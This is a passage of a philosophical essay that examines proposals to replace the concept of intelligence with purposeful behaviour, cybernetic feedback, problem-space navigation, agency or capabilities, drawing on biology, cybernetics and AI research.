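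When the choice of system matters, a profile is more useful than a ranking. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes one way to build such a profile. Each test question is rated from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of each capability, and a statistical model estimates the system's capabilities from the questions it gets right and wrong. With results from only one system, the statistics alone can't distinguish a capability the system is strong in from one that matters more to success. But an employer could compare the profile with what a job requires. A hospital that wants help with X-rays could then see that a model is excellent with written case notes but unreliable with images, a difference its average score would hide.

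## Replacing intelligence with purposeful behaviour

A concept of intelligence that works like fitness can cover a crow, a child and a language-model agent, but the word still makes people think of human minds. Biologists ran into this problem when some began to study "plant neurobiology" and argued about whether plants are intelligent or conscious. The argument was partly about words, because "neurobiology" and "intelligence" come from the study of animals and people. *Towards an interdisciplinary framework about intelligence* (Palanca-Castan, Sánchez Tajadura and Cofré, 2021) uses the case to argue for a new term, "purposeful behaviour", for what plants, animals and machines have in common.

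### Two senses of "intelligence"

Palanca-Castan and colleagues define intelligence in the strict sense as the ability to know something with awareness. They trace this sense to the Latin *intellegere*, which medieval philosophers took to mean "to read inward". In the broad sense, intelligence is only the ability to process information, which cells, plants and computers all have. On their view, a computer can store the text of a medical textbook without knowing any medicine.

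Palanca-Castan and colleagues want scholars to reserve "intelligence" for the strict sense. Purposeful behaviour is behaviour directed at an explicit or implicit goal by a system that gathers and processes information. The goal can be as specific as winning at chess or as vague as staying alive. Someone who adopts both terms can say that a program behaves purposefully without taking a position on whether it is aware of anything.

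The proposal therefore narrows the concept of intelligence and adds that of purposeful behaviour, but neither suits other animals well. Palanca-Castan and colleagues write that only human intelligence is strictly intelligence, and that we can speak of other animals' intelligence only by analogy. But they also argue that human intelligence must have evolved in small steps, and that biologists gain nothing by calling every other organism unintelligent. A biologist who follows their usage has no word for what a chimpanzee shares with a person but not with a thermostat, because purposeful behaviour covers all three.

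In an October 2020 draft, Palanca-Castan and colleagues called the same framework "a proposal for a working definition of intelligence". They dropped that sentence before publication but barely changed the framework, so the move from extending the concept of intelligence to replacing it was mostly a change of wording.

### Three dimensions of purposeful behaviour

Palanca-Castan and colleagues describe purposeful behaviour along three dimensions:

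- Access to information includes senses, memory and communication. A thermostat has one temperature reading, while killer whales have sophisticated senses and learn hunting techniques from their elders.
- Information processing is the ability to filter and transform information, including the amount a system can hold in mind at once.
- Behavioural space is the range of things a system can do, given its structure and surroundings.

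They measure behavioural space in absolute terms. AlphaGo can do everything there is to do in a game of Go, but a crab could push stones around a real board in just as many ways. The crab can also catch prey, moult and dig holes in the sand, so its behavioural space is far larger, even though AlphaGo is much better at Go.

A system needs at least a little of all three. A library holds a lot of information but can't use it. A calculator processes information but does not act on its own, and a pocket multi-tool has many uses but neither gathers nor processes information.

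A system that is high on two dimensions has abilities that neither dimension would produce alone. With plenty of information and the power to process it, a system can learn and predict, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. A system with plenty of information and a large behavioural space, but little processing, can regulate itself through many preset reactions, as a forest does. Its trees exchange nutrients and chemical signals through underground fungi, and when insects attack one tree, others start to defend themselves, including some far away.

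Processing combined with a large behavioural space produces ingenuity. Octopuses have short lives, short memories and little company, which limits their information, but they play with unfamiliar objects and find new uses for their arms. Crows and their relatives score highly on all three dimensions and can plan. Some hide food, remember how quickly each kind spoils, and move it later if another bird was watching when they hid it.

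| System | Access to information | Processing | Behavioural space | Purposeful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | high | none | none | no |
| Calculator | key presses only | high | none | no |
| Thermostat | minimal | minimal | minimal | yes, barely |
| AlphaGo | high | high | low | yes |
| Crab | limited | limited | much larger than AlphaGo's | yes |
| Fungal network | high | low | high | yes |
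| Octopus | fairly low | high | high | yes |
| Crow | high | high | high | yes |
| Language-model agent (2026) | high | high | depends on its tools | yes |

The last row applies the same criteria to a kind of system that did not exist in 2021, when it was reasonable to write that most artificial systems have very limited behavioural spaces. A language model without tools can only produce text, but one with access to a company bank account can also run a shop, even if it does so poorly. The rating therefore applies to the model together with its tools.

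A well-equipped agent belongs with the crow, for which the framework predicts planning and the ability to act before a problem arises. Agents do plan, as predicted, but this is weak evidence for the framework because almost any theory would predict that a system with more information, more processing and more options can do more.

### Purpose as feedback

None of the three dimensions measures purpose. A mousetrap detects pressure, compares it with a threshold and snaps shut, so it has a little of each. The calculator is a harder case because an eight-digit display can show a hundred million different numbers, whereas a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. Palanca-Castan and colleagues exclude the calculator because it lacks "behavioral autonomy", but autonomy is not one of their dimensions.

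During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else.

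"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that only some machines are purposeful. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not toward any particular final state. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but it will fire just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because the purpose is part of how it works. It detects how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error, a process called negative feedback.

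Feedback explains why the thermostat belongs in the table and the calculator does not. When a thermostat turns on the heating, it changes the temperature it will measure next, and it turns the heating off when the room is warm enough. A calculator's answer affects its next input only through the person pressing the keys. The mousetrap doesn't qualify either, because it can't correct a miss.

The feedback account can also distinguish a thermostat from a cat. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which requires predicting one path. A person trying to hit a moving target with a stone has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction, while humans can reach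 quite high ones.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but they also described purposeful behaviour without it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the movement. We can resolve this inconsistency by watching the snake for longer, because a snake that misses and aims again is using feedback between strikes, even if it uses none during them.

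*Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, by the philosopher Richard Taylor, attacked these definitions (Taylor, 1950). Taylor objected that Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless rock would be behaving if other things moved around it. This does little to weaken their account of purpose, because they also required a purposeful object to supply the energy for its own actions. Taylor's more serious objection is that they defined the goal as a "definite correlation" with something else but never defined "correlation", and any two objects stand in some relation.

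### Bringing back "cybernetics"

Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics" in 1948, after the Greek word for a ship's helmsman. The philosopher David Gunkel proposes reviving that name to replace "artificial intelligence". He thinks an existing name may work better than a new one. One new name, the writer Ted Chiang's "applied statistics", would not fit older AI programs that follow handwritten logical rules.

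Gunkel gives three reasons. Cybernetics deals with how systems make decisions, so it avoids speculation about whether they are conscious. It can study what a machine's use of language achieves without settling whether there is a mind behind the words. And it has covered animals and machines from the start, whereas the Dartmouth proposal took human abilities as its standard. The ANU School of Cybernetics, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2020), wants to revive the subject because discussions of AI tend to look at the technology and ignore the systems and settings around it.

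Calling the field "cybernetics" would do some good, because newspaper readers who learn of progress in cybernetics are less likely to picture an artificial person, though science fiction could change that. McCarthy avoided the word partly because he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him.

But the name of a field can't replace a concept of intelligence. People want to know whether one system will cope with a new problem better than another, and it makes no sense to ask which of two systems is more cybernetic. Gunkel's main example, the thermostat, shows how to describe control without mentioning minds, but not how to describe the difference between a thermostat and a program that proves theorems.

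### Is a concept that covers thermostats any use?

A concept can apply to nearly everything and still be useful. A grain of sand and a planet both have mass, and the concept of mass is useful because physicists can measure how much each has and predict how it will move. Similarly, the concept of purposeful behaviour can include a thermostat and still be useful if we can say how much more of each dimension a crow has than a thermostat.

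Palanca-Castan and colleagues don't give units for any of the dimensions. They suggest asking whether killer whales have more processing power than humans, but don't say how to find out. Behavioural space looks easiest to measure because we could count behaviours, but the count depends on how we divide them up. AlphaGo has at most 362 options on each turn, including passing, but if we count whole games, it has more options than there are atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, a crab that digs in a thousand places could be counted as having one behaviour or a thousand.

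They also require the dimensions to vary independently, though they expect the dimensions to rise together. When the ancestors of octopuses evolved arms, for example, they gained new things to do, new sensations and a need for more processing. These claims are compatible. Height and weight rise together in people, but we know they are two quantities because some people are tall and light and others are short and heavy. AlphaGo, the octopus and the fungal network similarly show that the dimensions are distinct, since each is low on a different one.

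Those ratings are debatable. AlphaGo's only outside information was the rules of Go and the positions on the board. Palanca-Castan and colleagues rate its access to information as high because it generated millions of games for itself, but generating games is a kind of processing. They also count memory as access to information and working memory as processing. If one ability can raise a system's score on either dimension, the dimensions are not yet clearly separate.

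In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) show what a more exact version might look like by measuring two properties of an agent in bits. Plasticity is how much the agent's observations influence its later actions, and empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one, because it can bring about more outcomes. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both, which resembles the rule that purposeful behaviour needs a little of every dimension.

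Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities can be in tension. Their proof uses a conservation law:

total information shared by actions and observations = influence of observations on actions + influence of actions on observations

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each turn and then sees a red or a green light. Over 100 turns, the buttons and lights can share at most 100 bits. If the lights are random and the agent always presses the button that matches the last light, its observations fully determine its actions, but its actions have no influence on the lights. If the agent instead presses buttons at random and each press determines the colour of the light, its actions fully determine its observations, but its observations have no influence on its actions. An agent can be anywhere between these extremes, but its influence on the lights and their influence on it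 can't both be at their maximum.

These quantities are exact and don't depend on whether the agent is an animal or a machine. But they measure the amount of influence, not how well the agent uses it. The agent that presses buttons at random has the most empowerment possible, even though it isn't pursuing anything.

### Navigating problem spaces

Palanca-Castan and colleagues introduced a new term to avoid calling a fungus intelligent. The biologist Michael Levin and several collaborators instead broaden the concept of intelligence. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) start from the psychologist William James's description of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". They then define intelligence as competence in navigating a space, and apply the definition to cells and tissues as well as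 whole animals.

Here, a space is a collection of states with some measure of how far apart they are. A rat in a maze moves through ordinary space. A developing embryo moves through a space of possible body shapes, and a cell that switches genes on and off moves through a space of possible patterns of gene activity. On this view, an implanted insulin pump is a simple robot that navigates the space of blood-sugar levels.

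Fields and Levin's best example is a flatworm in a solution of barium. Barium blocks channels that the worm's nerve cells need, and its head soon disintegrates. The rest of the worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells divide too slowly to try every combination of genes. Nobody knows how the cells find a combination that works. Fields and Levin suggest that they may treat the damage as a case of a more familiar problem, such as overexcited nerves, for which they already have a response.

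This proposal keeps the word "intelligence" but gives it a much wider meaning, and it does the same with words such as "memory" and "decision". Critics object to this wider use. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) reports the philosopher Fred Adams's complaint that writers on cells use such words loosely. For Adams, real cognition requires representations that present a thing in a particular way and can be mistaken. Carrie Figdor objects to ascribing the same mental functions to distantly related species without considering their separate evolutionary histories. Loy and colleagues found that some experiments on learning in single-celled organisms did not replicate.

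Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Adams with another flatworm experiment. Researchers altered the voltage pattern in one-headed worms. The worms still looked normal, but when they were cut, they grew back with two heads, and they did so again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern therefore stores the body that the cells will build if the worm is injured, rather than describing its present body.

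This is good evidence that the tissue stores a target. But so does a thermostat, which can be set to 20 degrees while the room is at 15. If storing a target is enough for cognition, thermostats have some, and if it isn't, the two-headed worms don't show that the tissue does. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply with their view that we should judge any ascription of cognition by whether it leads to discoveries.

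The two proposals cover nearly the same systems. A supporter of one would say the worm's tissue behaves purposefully, while a supporter of the other would call it intelligent. Without either word, they could still disagree about whether methods for studying animal behaviour will help biologists predict and control what tissues do, and they could test that in a laboratory.

### Measuring the efficiency of a search

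Chis-Ciure and Levin go further than Palanca-Castan and colleagues by offering a number. They describe a problem with five elements: the possible states, the moves between them and what each move costs, the constraints that rule out some moves, a way of evaluating states, and how many steps ahead the system can look. They then compare the system's search for a good state with a blind search that moves at random:

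K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's search)

A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means the search is ten times more efficient.

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a randomly moving amoeba would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to reach food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. A real amoeba follows a chemical trail and takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient and gives a K of about 2.2. A different standard formula for random movement would halve the random search time but lower K only to about 1.9.

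The calculation for the flatworm in barium assumes that the worm must change the activity of exactly ten of the roughly 2,700 genes that respond to barium. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm grows its new head in 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

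This result depends almost entirely on the assumption about ten genes. If we keep everything else the same and change only that number, we get:

| Genes that must change | Approximate K |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, partly because they left out many other genes that the worm might have had to search through. But they also assumed that the worm's cells would have to find one particular combination and that partly correct combinations wouldn't help them find it. If cells could change one gene at a time and keep each change that helped, they would need at most tens of thousands of trials, which 100,000 cells could run in a single round. A K of 21 therefore rules out blind search, which nobody believed in, but it doesn't show that the worm searches cleverly.

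The worm may not search at all. If its cells already have a response to overexcited nerves, as Fields and Levin suggest, they retrieve that response, and K measures the size of a search they didn't need to make. Block's look-up machine would have an enormous K for the same reason. An ordinary computer program can also have a high K. To find a word in a dictionary of 100,000 entries by repeatedly halving the list, a program needs at most 17 steps, while checking entries at random would take about 100,000. Its K is about 3.8, well above the amoeba's, and increases with the number of entries.

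K also depends on what we count as a constraint. A marble released at the edge of a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than one that moves at random, so it seems to have a positive K. We can avoid this by counting gravity as a constraint, since the marble can't roll uphill by itself. The random search may then use only the moves that gravity allows, and K falls to zero. But a thermostat's wiring also allows it only one action at each temperature, and if we count the wiring as a constraint, its K is zero too. To get a useful answer, we have to decide which causes belong to the problem and which belong to the system that solves it, and the formula includes no rule for doing so.

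Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the blind search we compare it with, and that it applies only relative to a stated problem. They consider it a virtue that anyone who calculates K must make these choices explicit. That is fair, and K could be very useful for comparing two worms, or two programs, on one problem. But we can't use it to conclude that a flatworm is more intelligent than an amoeba, because the values 2.2 and 21 were calculated for different problems.

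### Goals without a mind or a designer

Each of these proposals relies on the idea of a goal. People's goals usually come from their own minds, and machines' goals come from their designers, but a concept that also covers fungi and flatworms can't require goals to have either source.

Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. This is too broad, because someone may interpret a river as trying to reach the sea. Fields and Levin allow such interpretations but treat them as hypotheses, which we should keep only if they help us predict and control the system. The river hypothesis is useless by that standard, because we can already predict from gravity what the water will do if we build a dam. The hypothesis that a torpedo is aiming at a certain ship is more useful, because it lets us predict that the torpedo will turn when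 the ship does.

The feedback account gives us a way to identify a system's goal. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* describes organisms as collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive. A driver on a windy road turns the wheel back and forth, but the view of the lane ahead stays much the same. So we can look for a goal by disturbing a system and seeing what it keeps steady. The method works whether an engineer chose the target, as with a thermostat, or evolution did, as with body temperature. It is therefore origin-neutral, as Coelho Mollo requires, and doesn't depend on the system having a mind.

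Identifying a system's goal by what it keeps steady is less helpful when something goes wrong. Suppose a faulty thermostat is set to 20 degrees but keeps the room at 25. By this test, its goal is 25 and it is working perfectly. To call it faulty, we need a standard that doesn't come from its current behaviour. For a thermostat, we can appeal to what its maker intended, and many philosophers appeal to natural selection in the case of organisms. A heart's function is to pump blood, they say, because pumping blood is what hearts were selected for.

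Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard of what a part should do in the organism as it is now. A heart should pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it, and it depends on the rest of the body. Habits can support one another in a similar way. Barandiaran and Rama count behaviour as goal-directed only if the system starts an action in relation to a goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and recognises success, persists or gives up as appropriate.

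A language-model agent can do all three. It starts work on a faulty program, tries another repair when the first one fails, and stops when the tests pass. But repairing programs does not keep the agent in existence, so on this account its standard of success must come from elsewhere. Barandiaran and Rama explain well how organisms can make mistakes without a designer, but making self-maintenance a condition of having goals would in effect bring back Bruiger's restriction to living things.

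We can use one definition of a goal for both organisms and machines if we only want to predict what they will do. To judge that a system has failed, we also have to say whose standard we are using, and the answer may be different for a worm and a program.

Even in simple cases, goals are hard to identify from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids towards a goal square. The model chose good moves less often as the grids grew larger and more crowded, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

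The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its bad moves took it closer to the key. An observer who saw only those runs could not tell whether the model wanted the key, was confused about what the key was for, or had learned from its training that keys usually matter.

Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs to read information from the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. A move that looks aimless on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's inaccurate one. They conclude that researchers need to look inside agents as well as at their behaviour. This conclusion is easier to accept for goals than for understanding, because we know to look for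 a state that stands for the target and guides what the system does.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes having an ability from being willing to use it towards a goal. Most of the models it tested did not fully use their abilities. The three dimensions of purposeful behaviour leave out this willingness. Two agents with the same information, processing and tools would get identical scores even if one gave up after the first obstacle and the other kept going for days, though we would ordinarily say that the second behaved more purposefully.

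### What the new concepts explain

A replacement for intelligence should explain something that the old concept does not, and feedback has the best record of doing so. If a machine steering towards a moving light overcorrects, it swings too far one way, then further the other way, and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something very similar in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. At rest these people seem normal, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis nobody would get from the idea that the patient or the machine lacks intelligence.

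The three dimensions help diagnose failures. Palanca-Castan and colleagues point out that governments at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had enormous behavioural spaces but too little accurate information about the virus. A slow bureaucracy, by contrast, often collects information faster than it can process it. Calling either of them unintelligent would not show whether it needed better information or more capacity to process it. Similarly, when a language-model agent fails at a task, its owner can check whether it lacked a document, misread it or had no tool for acting on it.

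The idea of navigation has helped biologists too. Thinking of regeneration as movement towards a stored target leads them to look for the target and try to change it, and the experiments with two-headed worms show that this can work. This could matter in medicine, because changing a target may be much easier than controlling every cell that helps build an organ. But the useful part of the theory is the stored target, which an engineer would call a set point. The experiments would have been just as successful if nobody had described the worm's tissue as intelligent.

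None of these concepts helps much with the comparison that started the dispute. Palanca-Castan and colleagues admit that their framework, taken to its conclusion, makes humans "scaled-up crows", and that it is too general to describe reason or symbolic thought. It would give high scores to a person and a language model that can both prove theorems, but also to a crow, which can't. Their usage also doesn't settle whether a language model is intelligent. If "intelligence" now means knowing with awareness, answering that requires finding out whether the model is aware of anything, and its proofs are poor evidence of that.

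## Replacing intelligence with agency or capability

"Purposeful behaviour" is an unfamiliar phrase that people would have to learn. "Agency" and "capability" are already familiar and might serve instead. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes artificial systems in terms of agency, the power to act on an environment and bring about outcomes. Some researchers who study the risks of AI prefer to talk about capabilities, meaning what a system can be shown to do. The European Union's AI Act does not use intelligence as a criterion in its definition of an AI system.

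### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, claims that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. His argument has four premises:

1. A system can be an agent without having a mind, as long as it interacts with its surroundings, does some things unprompted, and learns.
2. Some AI systems are agents in this sense, and what they do often succeeds.
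3. These systems work with the form of the texts they process and not with the meaning, so they understand nothing.
4. Whatever understands nothing is not intelligent.

If all four are true, some systems act successfully without being intelligent, which Floridi thinks is new. A sea wave affects the world, but it can't learn to affect it better. Until now, people had credited agency that includes this kind of learning only to natural beings, such as animals, and supernatural ones, such as gods.

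The first premise goes back to a paper that Floridi and J. W. Sanders published in 2004. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out its three conditions:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act upon each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without directly responding to an interaction.
- Adaptivity: the agent can change the rules by which it changes its state.

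*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that these conditions leave out goals. The conditions are also easy to meet. A smart thermostat that turns the heating on at six and learns when the household gets up counts as an agent, although a plain thermostat does not, because it only reacts to the temperature and never changes how it reacts.

Language models are a less clear case. Floridi linked ChatGPT's agency to reinforcement learning, training in which a system learns from rewards. But a chatbot does nothing until someone types to it, so it is barely autonomous. A language-model agent that spends hours testing and revising a program more clearly meets the conditions.

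Floridi also holds that agency can be realised in more than one way. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he distinguishes artificial agency from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of ordinary machines and the intentions of human beings. Fourie reports that the philosopher Christian List similarly thinks biological, social and electronic systems can all be agents. A company, for example, can pursue a goal that none of its employees has.

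Someone could say the same about intelligence, and many people do. Floridi blocks this with the fourth premise, which defines intelligence by what goes on inside a system, although the first premise defines agency by what the system can do. Other combinations are possible. Suppose that a language-model agent meets the three conditions and solves hard problems, but has no mind and understands nothing. Whether it is an agent, and whether it is intelligent, then depends on the definitions:

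| | Intelligence requires understanding | Intelligence requires only the right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agency requires only the three conditions | an agent but not intelligent | an agent and intelligent |
| Agency requires a mind | neither | intelligent but not an agent |

Floridi's view is in the top left. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* is closer to the opposite corner. It accepts that language models have some intelligence but doubts that they are agents, because it reserves that word for systems that things can be "up to". In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano notes that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how we define the term.

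People in all four corners could agree about everything the system does. The argument is therefore a proposal about how to talk, not proof that AI lacks intelligence in every sense of the word. We should judge it by whether talking that way is useful. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, suggests one way it could be. Lawyers and regulators could ask what kind of agents these systems are and what we should do about their presence, instead of debating whether AI really thinks.

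### Which parts of the argument have lasted

Floridi supported the third premise in 2023 with a list of failures. Language models invented references, got simple arithmetic wrong and wrote faulty crochet patterns. ChatGPT failed to answer "Laura" when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Google's chatbot Bard gave incorrect information in a demonstration, and the company lost more than $100 billion in market value. Floridi said this is what happens when one does things with "zero intelligence".

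Much of this evidence is now out of date. Difficulty with simple mathematics is no longer a good reason to doubt that language models understand anything, now that Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Language models still invent answers, often with misplaced confidence. But Floridi never relied on particular mistakes lasting, and noted at the time that developers kept correcting them.

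By 2025 Floridi was relying on analogies instead. He compared AI to a dishwasher in an interview with Public Seminar. A visitor who sees clean plates can't tell whether a person or a machine washed them, though the two do it very differently. Floridi concluded that we can infer nothing about a process from a good result. If so, his view has survived the performance of current AI systems only because no proof or program they produce could ever count against it.

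Results do give some evidence of how they were produced, however. Someone who looked at many loads of washing-up would soon notice differences between machine-washed and hand-washed dishes, such as baked-on sauce that a person would have scrubbed off. Similarly, a program's mistakes, and the kinds of problem it can and can't solve, are evidence about how it works, and Floridi treated them as such in 2023.

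His other analogy is a jigsaw puzzle with a million pieces. A person on one side of a transparent screen sees a painting, Raphael's *The School of Athens*, gradually appear. The machine works from the other side, where the pieces are blank and white, and fits them together by shape. The person can hardly resist thinking that the machine knows what it is depicting.

The jigsaw analogy assumes that the shapes of the pieces have nothing to do with the picture. That is true of a jigsaw, because a manufacturer could cut any picture into the same pieces, but the form of a text depends heavily on what the text is about. A system that learns which words follow "Dallas" and "Austin" can also learn something about Texas, and researchers have found internal states that stand for Texas in one such model. Whether that amounts to understanding is the same question that divides people over Searle's Chinese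 room, and the analogy doesn't help answer it.

Floridi's account of where AI succeeds has lasted better. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains that he thinks AI works well when people adapt the environment to it, which he calls enveloping. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates in a sealed box with racks and jets of water instead of washing them at a sink as a person would. Enveloping often turns a difficult task, which takes skill, into a complex one, which takes many steps but little skill. Chess similarly suits machines because its rules fix every possible move, whereas the rules of football only forbid some of the things players might otherwise do.

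Recent results fit this account fairly well. AI has made some of its most impressive progress on proofs that a program can check because they are written in Lean. The AI that lost money running a shop had to deal with staff and customers whom nobody had adapted to it. But people also do better in suitable surroundings. A surgeon works better in an operating theatre than in a field, which does not show that the surgeon understands nothing. We can accept that enveloping explains a great deal about AI without concluding that AI has no intelligence.

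### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency are too broad. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is cut off. To bring food to the mouth, the boneless tentacle has to bend at the right points, and its own nerves determine where, without instructions from the brain.

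The tentacle is therefore interactive and autonomous. Figà-Talamanca also counts it as adaptive, because it seems to store movement patterns that the octopus has learned from experience. If all three conditions hold, the tentacle is an agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition. But we would normally say that the octopus fetches the food and the tentacle is only part of how it does so.

To explain why, Figà-Talamanca imagines a severed tentacle that picks up food and bends exactly as before. The food no longer has a mouth to reach, so an observer can't tell whether the tentacle is fetching, inspecting or twitching. We can interpret its movements as an action only by referring to the whole octopus. Figà-Talamanca thinks the same is true of AI. Software that plans a car's route is "driving" only because someone wants to go somewhere. He therefore proposes calling AI systems scaffolds, meaning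 parts of the environment that people use to think and act. They are more responsive than hammers, and when someone uses one, it can be hard to say whose action results.

The claim that the tentacle is adaptive is the weakest part of the example. Performing a stored movement is different from changing the rules for choosing one, and researchers have only inferred that the tentacle learns its patterns. Floridi could reply that a tentacle interacts and acts by itself but doesn't meet his third condition, adaptability.

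Even if a severed tentacle does meet all three, today's AI agents are easier to interpret. Figà-Talamanca considers a ship's crew, whose work fully makes sense only as part of a voyage, and replies that we can still see what each sailor is trying to do, which isn't true of the compass. By that test, an agent that repairs software is more like a sailor than a compass. Someone who watched it try a repair, run the tests and try another repair could work out what it was doing without knowing who had asked for it.

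A better reason to deny that AI systems are agents is that they don't have goals of their own. Figà-Talamanca requires an agent to have what he calls functional unity, meaning that it both generates and pursues its goals. An octopus's tentacle pursues goals without generating them, while its brain arguably generates goals but can't pursue them without the rest of the animal. Most AI agents have only the goals that a user or developer gives them and the intermediate steps they work out for themselves. A taxi driver also goes where the passenger says, but has other goals, such as earning a living.

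This difference between AI agents and octopuses makes "agency" a questionable name for what Floridi has in mind. Figà-Talamanca asks how far we can stretch a concept before it loses its original meaning, and suggests that a new category would be better than a special kind of agency with exceptions. The concept may still be useful, whatever its name, because a regulator may well want to pick out systems that act and learn without constant supervision.

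### How much mind "agency" implies

Replacing "intelligence" with "agency" would help most if people found agency less controversial. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, doubts that they should find it less controversial. AI researchers often hesitate to claim that their systems understand anything but casually call them agents, although the two claims raise similar problems. On standard philosophical accounts, agents act for reasons, and nothing can have reasons without some intelligence or understanding. On these accounts, "agency without intelligence" is close to a contradiction.

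Other writers connect agency with the mind or with life. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that philosophers commonly explain actions by an agent's beliefs and desires, and that AI agents are not known to have such states. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that current language models are not agents. As Fourie explains, they require an agent to set its own boundaries, to have standards that come from its own conditions of existence, and to regulate its exchanges with its environment. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as central to the development of intelligence, which makes agency and intelligence harder to separate.

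The dispute about intelligence reappears as a dispute about agency, with much the same positions. Facal (2026), a conference report in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between how computer scientists and philosophers use the word. Computer scientists often call something an agent if it takes in information and acts on it, without implying that it has experiences or can be responsible for anything.

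Wong mentions a possible way around this problem. Some philosophers think there are primitive actions, which need neither reasons nor a mind. If very simple animals can act in this way, perhaps machines can too. But then agency without intelligence is much older than AI, and what Floridi describes is new only in that systems can now succeed at tasks, such as writing a summary or proving a theorem, that people had needed intelligence to do.

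"Agent" also has an everyday ambiguity that "intelligence" lacks. It can mean someone who acts for a client, as an estate agent does, or someone who acts on their own behalf, as when we speak of a person's sense of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests that the common law on agents who act for others could help us analyse AI agents. A program that books flights for its user fits that first meaning fairly well. But a reader who hears that AI has "agency" may take the second meaning and conclude that the program, not the company that sells it, should be responsible for what it does.

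Fourie tries to prevent this by separating legal from moral agency. A newborn can have legal rights but can't sign a contract, and a company can sign one even if it has no conscience. In principle, a legislature could let an AI system create rights and duties through its actions without holding that it has motives or deserves blame. Fourie admits it is unclear how anyone would punish such a system, or whether the penalty would fall on the company behind it. The distinction is useful, but drawing it means telling people which parts of the ordinary idea of agency to ignore, and we could do the same with "intelligence".

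### Talking about capabilities

In discussions of catastrophic risk, the word "intelligence" can start an argument that has little to do with the danger. Someone warns that people could lose control of a very intelligent machine, and someone else replies that machines aren't conscious and so can't be intelligent. The warning didn't depend on consciousness. Some AI safety researchers therefore prefer to say "capabilities" or "competence" in this context, and "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". They give several reasons:

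- People associate intelligence with being human, alive, conscious or emotional, and a system can be dangerous without being any of these.
- The word also has associations with harmful beliefs and ideologies.
- Critics can dismiss any achievement by saying that it doesn't show "true" intelligence.
- People tend to connect intelligence with mathematics more than with politics, although skill at manipulating people may be more dangerous.
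- Intelligence can sound like an ideal that no real system could reach, whereas "competence" invites us to ask what the system is competent at.

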